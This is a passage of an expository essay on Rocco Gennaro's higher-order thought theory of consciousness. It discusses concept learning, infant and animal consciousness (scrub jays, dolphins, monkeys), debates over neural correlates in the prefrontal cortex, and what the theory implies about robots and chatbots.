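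For example, suppose a child has come across 100 trees, 80 of which triggered the representation, and 200 shrubs, 30 of which triggered it. Because the rate is higher for trees (0.8) than for shrubs (0.15), the representation is about trees, and the 30 shrub cases were mistakes.

The rate matters here, not the total. If the child had come across 1,000 shrubs, the same rate would give 150 shrub cases, more than the 80 tree cases, but trees would still be the more efficient cause. Brown also says the rule depends on which class causes the representation more often overall. On that wording, the child in this example would have the concept SHRUB, so the efficiency version is better.

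This account suits Gennaro's theory of learning, because an encounter can trigger a representation without being conscious. But it needs some limit on which classes to compare. Suppose 50 of the 100 trees were oaks and produced 48 of the 80 responses. The rate for oaks is 0.96, higher than the 0.8 for trees in general. Taken literally, the rule would make this the concept OAK, even though the child applies it to most of the other trees.

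### What an infant would have to think

In *Animals, consciousness, and I-thoughts* (2009), Gennaro uses "I-thoughts" to mean thoughts about one's own mental states or about oneself in some sense. An infant who thinks "I am in pain" needs some version of the concept PAIN as well as SELF. Brown's list of innate concepts includes SELF but no concept of a mental state. If the list is complete, the infant would have to acquire PAIN before her first conscious pain, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that newborns can suffer.

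Gennaro thinks his critics demand too much of I-thoughts because they confuse these thoughts with introspection. Children often cannot identify their own recent thoughts before the age of seven or eight, but on his theory that is a limit on conscious higher-order thought. To be conscious, an infant needs only unconscious higher-order thought, which he compares to "pre-reflective self-awareness". At its simplest, this might be a sense of herself as distinct from other things and a rough ability to tell one kind of feeling from another.

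It is disputed whether infants have even that much. *Self-concernment without self-reference* offers two ways to read the evidence about infants and animals without language. If the evidence is convincing, they have primitive concepts of themselves, which gives infants the "I" that Gennaro needs. If it is not, their states are better understood as containing no representation of a self, and infants have no I-thoughts. A baby's hunger would then concern her without representing her, much as "it's raining" can concern London without mentioning it.

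Psychologists have had a similar dispute about whether infants have concepts of mental states. Rakoczy (2012), in *Do infants have a theory of mind?*, argues that the two sides talk past each other because they understand the question in radically different ways. Gennaro and his critics could easily do the same. If responding differently to pain and hunger is enough to have concepts of them, infants surely qualify, but so might a simple device that responds differently to two of its own internal signals.

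Adams and Shreve say that people with severe autism do not apply mental concepts to themselves or to others. Some of these people have synaesthesia, in which one kind of perception triggers an unusual experience of another kind, such as seeing a printed number as coloured. These experiences are conscious, so Adams and Shreve conclude that consciousness does not require thoughts about mental states. Gennaro answers that this picture of autism is wrong or highly exaggerated. He needs a reply of this kind because he holds that no one can be conscious without having any mental concepts.

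Researchers also disagree about when infants become conscious. *Consciousness in the cradle* (2023) contrasts "late-onset" views, on which consciousness requires abilities that infants are unlikely to have in their first year, with "early-onset" views, on which it is probably present at or soon after birth. Gennaro's position is unusual because he combines early consciousness with a theory that many people would expect to imply a late start. A 2026 entry by Claudia Passos-Ferreira in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that the question is hard to settle because infants cannot report what they experience or follow instructions, and much perception and thinking can occur without consciousness. Researchers therefore have to combine several signs from behaviour and the brain, none of which is decisive alone. One is the attentional blink, a brief failure to notice the second of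 two things that appear in quick succession.

Better evidence of this kind could establish that infants are conscious, but it would not show that they have higher-order thoughts. If infants were conscious from birth but acquired I-thoughts only later, HOT theory would be false.

### Scrub jays and memory

In his encyclopedia chapter *Consciousness* (2018), Gennaro describes crippled chickens that choose feed containing a painkiller far more often than feed without it. Their choice is good evidence that chickens feel pain, but it does not show that they have thoughts about their pain. If we knew that higher-order thought theory was true, we could infer the thoughts from the pain. But Gennaro is answering critics who reject the theory because they doubt that animals have such thoughts, so he needs independent evidence of them.

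Gennaro finds evidence of episodic memory in the food-hoarding of western scrub jays. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson began testing whether an animal can remember together what happened, where and when, an approach that *Episodic Memory in Animals* (2024) calls the most prominent in the field. Scrub jays hide food and come back for it later. They prefer perishable food such as crickets to nuts, but crickets are worth retrieving only for the first few days. The experimenters controlled which hiding places the birds could reach at different times. A jay has to remember when it hid the food, as well as what and where, to stop looking for crickets once they have spoiled and switch to the nuts. Gennaro reports that the jays knew all three, even days later.

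Gennaro concludes that the jays have at least some episodic memory, in which people relive a past event, unlike semantic memory, which is knowledge of facts. He argues that episodic memory requires some concept of oneself because it involves recognising a past event as part of one's own past. A jay with such a concept could use it in an I-thought.

The experiments strongly support the claim that jays store information about kind, place and time. The inference from this to episodic memory is weaker, because a bird could know that there are old crickets under a particular stone without reliving the moment it put them there, just as most people know when and where they were born without remembering it. Gennaro describes episodic memory as an explicitly conscious kind of remembering, so attributing it to jays in that sense already assumes that they are conscious. Droege (2012), in *Assessing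 evidence for animal consciousness*, takes the controversy over jays to show the limits of behavioural evidence.

The step from memory to a self-concept is also uncertain. Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020) propose five dimensions along which animal consciousness can vary, and they treat integration across time and self-consciousness as separate dimensions. A jay could therefore do well on integration across time and poorly on self-consciousness. Clayton was one of the original experimenters. Her separation of the two dimensions does not refute Gennaro, but it means he needs a further argument to connect them.

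A self-concept would not be enough to give the jay an I-thought, which must also represent a mental state. A memory of hiding a cricket is about the cricket and perhaps the bird, but it need not be about any mental state. Koller accepts Gennaro's reasoning up to this point, including the conclusion that jays can form I-thoughts to at least a small extent. He may be conceding too much, since the caching experiments do not test whether a jay can represent its own seeing or remembering.

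In another, more directly relevant study, many jays that had hidden food while other birds were present later came back alone and moved it. Gennaro takes this to suggest that they know the others saw, or know, where the food is, which would mean they have a concept of a mental state. But a jay could do the same by following the rule "move the food if another bird was there", which requires no such concept.

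### Dolphins, monkeys and Carruthers

Researchers have also tested whether animals know when they are unsure. Gennaro describes an experiment in which J. David Smith and his colleagues trained a dolphin to compare sounds with a sample tone. The dolphin pressed one paddle if a sound matched the sample's pitch and another if it didn't. The researchers then made some comparisons extremely difficult and added a third paddle, called Escape. Pressing Escape earned a smaller reward than a correct answer but a larger one than a mistake. The dolphin used it much as humans and rhesus monkeys do in such tests. Gennaro concludes that the dolphin was aware of its own uncertainty, and so was in a metacognitive state, a mental state about another mental state.

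This is better evidence for his theory than the jays' memory, because uncertainty is a mental state and the dolphin seems to respond to it at the time. But Carruthers argued in 2008 that simpler, first-order explanations can account for every such result. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, Escape 0.6 and a mistake 0. If the dolphin's hearing supports "same pitch" with a probability of 0.9, pressing "same" is worth 0.9 on average, so it should answer. If the probability is only 0.5, either answer is worth 0.5, so it should choose Escape. The dolphin could choose well using these probabilities, which are all about the sounds, so it could be uncertain without representing its own uncertainty.

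Gennaro responds by questioning the preference for simpler explanations. This preference often relies on Morgan's canon, the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan's 1894 rule that one should not attribute an action to a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. Gennaro follows Derek Browne, who denies that this rule is the same as parsimony. If animals and humans behave alike across many tasks, it may be simpler to suppose that they do so for the same reasons than to invent a different low-level explanation for each task. This argument counts somewhat against explaining the jay's behavior by a rule about other birds, since that rule explains little else. It counts less against the explanation from probabilities, which applies to any task with uncertain rewards and may also describe what humans often do.

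Koller thinks there are good reasons to reject Morgan's canon. Without it, a first-order explanation would no longer be the best one by default, but it would still be an explanation. He also points out that nobody has proved that a first-order explanation will always be available. Overall, he finds it defensible to combine HOT theory with animal consciousness.

An experiment can rule out a particular first-order explanation if the animal does something the explanation does not predict. For example, if a dolphin trained on sounds immediately used the Escape paddle on a difficult visual task, it could not simply have learned to link certain sounds with the paddle. Ruling out all first-order explanations would be much harder. Higher-order thoughts are usually unconscious, so an animal that had them might behave exactly like one that tracked only how likely things were in the world. Comstock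 (2019), in *What Do We Need to Know to Know that Animals are Conscious*, rejects the view that metacognition and consciousness can occur separately. If he is right, a metacognitive dolphin is conscious, but researchers would still have to show that dolphins are metacognitive.

Carruthers has also argued that an animal with higher-order thoughts should be able to think about other creatures' minds. He cites experiments by Daniel Povinelli in which chimpanzees begged for food as readily from a person with a bucket over her head as from one who could see them. Gennaro doubts that thinking about one's own mind requires thinking about other minds, and he cites contrary evidence from rhesus monkeys. Laurie Santos and colleagues let monkeys take a grape from either a silent container or a noisy one while a human competitor looked away. The monkeys reliably chose the silent one, apparently because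 they understood that the person would hear the noisy one.

These monkeys may help Gennaro more than the jays do. A monkey that thinks "she can hear that" has the concept HEARING, which is the part of an I-thought that memory experiments leave out. According to Koller, Carruthers now accepts that some animals, especially primates, can attribute mental states (though not false beliefs) to others, but still denies that they have metacognition. Carruthers also holds that people know their own minds by applying to themselves the ability they use to read others' minds, so he needs to explain why a monkey could not do the same. Koller also criticises Gennaro for crediting most animals with a theory of mind without distinguishing its early stages from its later ones.

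Critics can still ask why anyone should accept a theory that makes animal consciousness depend on such evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* contrasts John Searle, who trusts our ordinary judgement that dogs have thoughts and feelings more than philosophical doubts about it, with Carruthers, who thinks his arguments can outweigh such judgements. Gennaro wants to keep both the judgement and the theory, so he needs higher-order thoughts to be widespread. He accepts that HOT theory may deny consciousness to more animals than some rival theories do, perhaps including insects and crustaceans. But he thinks it reasonable to extend his conclusions, mainly by analogy, from scrub jays to many other birds, and from monkeys and dolphins to dogs, lions and pigs. Scrub jays are a weak basis for conclusions about other birds, because they belong to a family known for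 its intelligence and, unlike pigeons, hide food and need to remember when they hid it.

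## Brain evidence and the question of machines

If infants and scrub jays have higher-order thoughts, their brains must be able to produce them. Gennaro's last thesis, the HOT-brain thesis, concerns how they might do so. It is the second step of an explanation that Brown sets out in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The first step reduces conscious experience to representation, in particular to a higher-order thought about a first-order state. The second reduces these representations to neural activity. Someone could accept the first step but doubt the second, and so hold a representational theory of consciousness without reducing the mind to the brain. Gennaro rejects that position and looks for higher-order thoughts in the brain.

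Gennaro could start from causal theories of representation, which he mentions in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On these theories, a mental state represents something because of a reliable causal connection between the two. Some cells might represent vertical edges, for example, because vertical edges reliably make them fire. A higher-order thought would need a similar connection with another state in the same brain. But many brain states respond reliably to other states, including those that regulate breathing, and few of them seem to be thoughts. Gennaro therefore has to explain which connections make a state a higher-order thought.

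### Feedback as a kind of thought

Gennaro's candidate is the feedback that he thinks connects the two parts of a conscious state. Visual signals travel from early brain areas to later ones, and other signals travel back. He regards the resulting conscious state as a global brain state. He also uses feedback to address the binding problem, the question of how the brain unites features it processes separately. For example, a red ball's colour and shape activate different brain areas, yet the viewer sees one red ball.

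Other researchers have proposed different neural correlates of consciousness. Francis Crick and Christof Koch suggested large groups of neurons that fire in synchrony, 35 to 75 times a second. In his encyclopedia article, Gennaro warns that some of the proposed correlates also seem to occur without consciousness. He adds that a correlation between two things does not show that they are identical, because one could cause the other or a third process could cause both. Both warnings apply equally to feedback loops.

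Fred Adams and Charlotte Shreve doubt that feedback amounts to thought. In a 2016 paper, which Gennaro quotes in his first reply, they argued that feedback is low-level processing that a person could not access even in principle. Relying on it, they said, "removes the 'higher' from the higher-order theories". Gennaro answered that most higher-order thoughts are unconscious anyway, and that feedback between lower and higher regions of the brain can be both unconscious and higher-order.

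Adams and Shreve replied in 2017 that activity in a "higher" brain area is not the same as a higher-order thought. A thought about an experience has to use the concept of an experience, and much of what happens in those areas uses no such concept. They cite research on second-language learners who say the new language sounds the same the second time they hear it, although recordings show that their brains already respond differently, so something has changed in higher areas without entering the learners' thoughts.

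In his second reply, *In Defense of H.O.T. Theory*, Gennaro explains that by "sub-personal" he means only that the subject is unaware of the state. He accepts that some sub-personal states may not be mental, but says he is not referring to those. This clarifies the term but does not quite answer the objection. A feedback signal with the content "I am seeing red" would be a higher-order thought, but one that merely strengthens the brain's response to red would not. Gennaro has not said how a neuroscientist could tell them apart.

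Adams and Shreve also ask how an unconscious thought can make another unconscious state conscious. Gennaro takes this as a request to solve the hard problem, and asks which reductive theory they prefer. He is right that the difficulty is not unique to his theory, because anyone who explains consciousness in terms of unconscious things has to explain how it can come from them.

### Synaesthesia and change blindness

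Adams and Shreve's original argument concerned the order of events. If certain numerals on a page of black figures form a triangle, it may immediately pop out in red for a viewer with synaesthesia, even though she did not know which shape to look for or whether there would be one. Adams and Shreve say that she first sees something red and triangular and only then has time to apply the concept "triangle". They object that on HOT theory the thought would have to come first.

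Gennaro replies that they wrongly assume people apply concepts consciously. He holds that the unconscious perception and the unconscious thought about it can both occur before the experience or at about the same time, perhaps only milliseconds apart. This is a good answer, since pop-out shows only that the viewer does not deliberate, and her brain may still have classified what she sees. But then how immediate an experience seems is not evidence for the theory either.

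Gennaro also suggests that a single higher-order thought could contain concepts from several senses. He thinks his view gains support from the hypothesis that synaesthesia results from cross-activation, in which sensory areas of the brain activate one another. This could explain where the extra colour that some synaesthetes see comes from. But the links are between sensory areas, so a first-order theorist can accept them just as easily.

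The second argument concerns change blindness. Weisberg and Rosenthal use it to support higher-order theories, but Adams and Shreve follow Fred Dretske in using it against these theories. Suppose someone looks over everything in a picture of a Boeing 747 and then everything in a second picture with one engine missing, but does not notice the change. Adams and Shreve say that she consciously experienced the engine, which is the difference between the pictures, without any thought that she was experiencing the difference. They conclude that she was in a conscious state without being conscious of being in it.

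Gennaro's *In Defense of H.O.T. Theory* answers that this argument confuses two claims, a mistake that the philosopher William Seager had identified in Dretske's argument in 1994. HOT theory denies the first claim, that a person can have a conscious state without being aware of having it, but allows the second, that she can have two similar conscious states without being aware that they differ. The viewer can have a higher-order thought about seeing the engine in the first picture and another about what she sees in the second, without having a thought that compares them. Seager's point defeats this argument, though he did not support HOT theory himself.

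Gennaro also doubts that people experience as much detail as Adams and Shreve suppose. He borrows Daniel Dennett's example of a room whose wallpaper shows hundreds of portraits of Marilyn Monroe. A visitor thinks she sees hundreds of Marilyns, but would probably not notice if six or seven were of another blonde woman. Gennaro likewise denies that a reader who glances at a page of print consciously experiences every word. Adams and Shreve think she does, though there are "too many words and too little time" for her to have a thought about each.

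### Does experience need the prefrontal cortex?

Gennaro treats higher-order thought as a form of self-consciousness, so he expects to find it in the brain areas that represent the self, according to Brown's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Brown, Rosenthal and the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau look instead to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe. Gennaro told Bright that he does not think all higher-order thoughts require prefrontal activity, but said it would be premature to claim to have all the answers. The question matters to his theory because such a requirement could exclude infants and many animals from consciousness.

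One experiment is central to this dispute. People who consciously see something usually also identify it better, so greater activity in a brain area might reflect better performance rather than experience. Lau and Passingham (2006), in *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness*, tried to separate the two. They compared conditions in which healthy people performed equally well but differed in how often they said they had seen the target.

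The target was a square or a diamond that flashed on a black screen. A second figure, the mask, then appeared around its outline and made it harder to see. Participants chose between "square" and "diamond", then said whether they had seen the target or guessed. In the two crucial conditions, the mask appeared 33 or 100 milliseconds after the target, according to MindBlog's *Brain correlates of visual consciousness* (2006), which gives edited extracts from the paper. Accuracy was very similar in both, but participants more often said they had guessed when the delay was 33 milliseconds. Lau and Passingham called this relative blindsight.

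In brain scans, only one area, in the middle of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, was more active at the longer delay. Activity in the parietal cortex, further back, did not differ significantly. When the researchers compared correct answers with incorrect ones, they found differences across a wide network that included parietal and temporal areas. They concluded that the prefrontal cortex is important for the subjective side of perception.

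Gennaro objects in the book that such experiments tend to require verbal reports and introspection, which ordinary conscious states do not need. Brown replies in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that the participants only pressed buttons and made judgments about external stimuli. That is true of their first answer, but for the second they had to say whether they had seen the target or guessed, which is a judgment about their own minds. Still, participants answered both questions at both delays, so the need to introspect does not by itself explain why the area was more active at one delay than at the other. To explain that, Gennaro would have to add that introspecting a clear experience takes more prefrontal activity than introspecting a faint one.

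Jannati and Di Lollo (2012) make a more damaging criticism in *Relative blindsight arises from a criterion confound in metacontrast masking*. They repeated the behavioural part of the experiment with 30 students and found the same pattern. Accuracy was about equal at delays of 35 and 105 milliseconds, but the students reported seeing the target less often at 35. They argue, however, that the students used different cues at the two delays. At the short delay, the target and mask merge into one image with four small black triangles. A viewer can work out the target's shape from these triangles, but she may well say that she guessed. At the long delay, she sees the shape itself.

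In their second experiment, 22 people had to say whether a dot was missing on the left or the right, so the cue was the same at every delay. Accuracy now matched at delays of 28 and 250 milliseconds, and at 56 and 112, but within each pair people also reported seeing the target equally often. A third experiment with 11 people changed one phrase in the instructions, from "if you actually saw the target" to "if you think that you saw" it. Participants then reported seeing the target much more often, though they were no more accurate. Balsdon and Azzopardi, in *Absolute and relative blindsight*, also found that the effect disappeared when they repeated Lau and Passingham's experiment and measured accuracy with a test that excludes response bias. These results give Gennaro a better reason to discount Lau and Passingham's experiment than his own objection does.

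Brown says that the prefrontal case does not depend on this one study. *A little history goes a long way toward understanding why we study consciousness the way we do today* (2020) reviews evidence from brain damage. In a patient with blindsight in only part of the visual field, the prefrontal cortex was more active during conscious perception than during blindsight. In another study, Nakamura and Mishkin damaged the frontal and parietal cortex on one side of monkeys' brains and cut those areas off from visual signals on the other side. The monkeys then behaved as if they were blind, although their visual cortex was still intact. This is evidence about causes and not just correlations, but the damage included parietal cortex. A monkey that could see but not use what it saw might also behave as if it were blind.

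Newer recordings do not settle the matter. In *The involvement of the human prefrontal cortex in the emergence of visual awareness* (2024), researchers reduced the influence of preparing to move, which can affect brain activity during a report. They still found prefrontal activity related to awareness 200 to 300 milliseconds after the stimulus. On the other side of the debate, *Single-neuron correlates of visual consciousness in human lateral occipital complex* (2025) identifies neurons whose activity correlates with conscious perception in a visual area towards the back of the brain. It compares them with findings from macaques, in which 60 to 90 per cent of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, change their activity with what the animal consciously perceives.

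Gennaro can accept both results, since the first does not show that every experience needs prefrontal activity and the second shows that visual areas also track experience. But first-order theorists such as Tye expect researchers to find consciousness at the back of the brain, so this finding alone would not favor Gennaro's theory over theirs. He would need evidence that the activity there, or in the areas that represent the self, includes thoughts about the visual state.

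### What Gennaro says about machines

Gennaro discusses machines in his encyclopedia article, though not in the seven theses. He considers Alan Turing's proposal that a machine thinks if it can convince a human questioner that it is human. He reports that many philosophers would not accept purely behavioural evidence of experience, and adds that using a word like "red" does not guarantee that a machine has the sensation of red or understands the word. He also writes that most programs have narrow uses, whereas Turing imagined a machine that one could ask about virtually anything. Chatbots such as ChatGPT have made that description outdated, but his point about words applies to them too.

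Gennaro then discusses John Searle's Chinese room argument. Searle imagines himself in a room, following English instructions for manipulating Chinese symbols so well that people outside think he understands Chinese, though he does not. He concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. Gennaro gives the reply that the whole room might understand even if Searle does not. Searle also claims that computers are not made of material with the right causal powers. Gennaro asks why a suitably built robot could not be conscious and leaves the question open, but he says that building a conscious Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek*, is "at best, still just science fiction".

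Gennaro (2026) has since written a book on the subject, *Dialogues on Minds, Machines, and AI*, which appeared in January 2026 in Routledge's *Philosophical Dialogues on Contemporary Problems* series. In it, three fictional college students, who study philosophy and cognitive science, computer engineering, and psychology respectively, talk over five lunches. They discuss the Chinese room, deep learning, ChatGPT and deepfakes, with a day each for metaphysics and ethics. The publisher's description says the conversations do not advocate any particular view, so the students' opinions can't be assumed to be Gennaro's own. In 2025, the University of Southern Indiana's *Illustrations of Ethics in AI* showed comics by the university's design students about whether AI could be conscious, using a script edited from Gennaro's draft.

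### What his theory implies about them

In *Rocco Gennaro*, a review of *The Consciousness Paradox* for *Minds and Machines*, Cole (2014) writes that theories like Gennaro's have an advantage over quantum theories of consciousness. They provide a "large-scale blueprint" for designing a system that would be conscious if the theory were correct. He says the same of several rival theories, so this is not a reason to prefer Gennaro's over them. But one can use the blueprint to work out what a conscious machine would need. The rest of this discussion is an inference from Gennaro's theory, not something Gennaro says himself.

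On Gennaro's theory, a robot would need a first-order state that represents damage to its arm before it could feel pain there. On his account of concepts, a representation gets its content from what has caused it most efficiently in the past, so a history of encounters with damage might give that state its content. The robot would also need concepts of itself and of pain, which it would combine in an unconscious thought, "I am in pain now". That thought would have to match the first-order state, and the two would have to be parts of one complex state in which each affects the other. A separate program that read the robot's error log and displayed "arm damaged" would not be enough, because it would have no effect on the state it described.

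A language model trained only on text may fail at the first stage. Its internal representation of "red" was caused mainly by the word "red" and the words near it, so on Gennaro's account the representation might be about words and not about the colour. A robot with a camera would not have this problem.

Rosenthal's theory requires less of a machine because it allows empty thoughts to produce experiences. A machine that had the right thought about being in pain could feel pain even if nothing in it represented damage, which Gennaro would deny. According to *AI and Consciousness* (2026), Lau, another higher-order theorist, argued with two co-authors in 2017 that a few straightforward changes could make self-driving cars conscious. On Gennaro's theory, the car would need concepts of itself and of its own mental states.

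A machine that met all these conditions might still not be conscious if Gennaro's second step identifies experience with a particular kind of neural activity. If that step only describes how human brains happen to carry the representations, other materials might carry them too. The first step does not mention neurons, so it allows for conscious machines.

If a chatbot says "I am in pain", that proves little about whether it feels pain. A recording could produce the same sentence, and the human writing that chatbots are trained on contains it many times. Even if the chatbot does think it is in pain, on Gennaro's theory it feels nothing unless it also has a matching first-order state. Silence would prove just as little, since a dog can be in pain without saying so.

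Engineers could learn more by changing the chatbot's internal states. If they changed a state that seemed to represent damage, kept the conversation the same, and the chatbot's reports of pain changed too, they would have evidence that the reports depended on that state. They would still have to show that the system applied a concept of pain to that state rather than merely detecting a signal. Gennaro's defence of infant consciousness makes his theory harder to apply here. If the standard for applying a concept is low enough for newborns to meet, a fairly simple machine might meet it too. If he raises the standard to exclude the machine, he has to show that newborns can still meet it.
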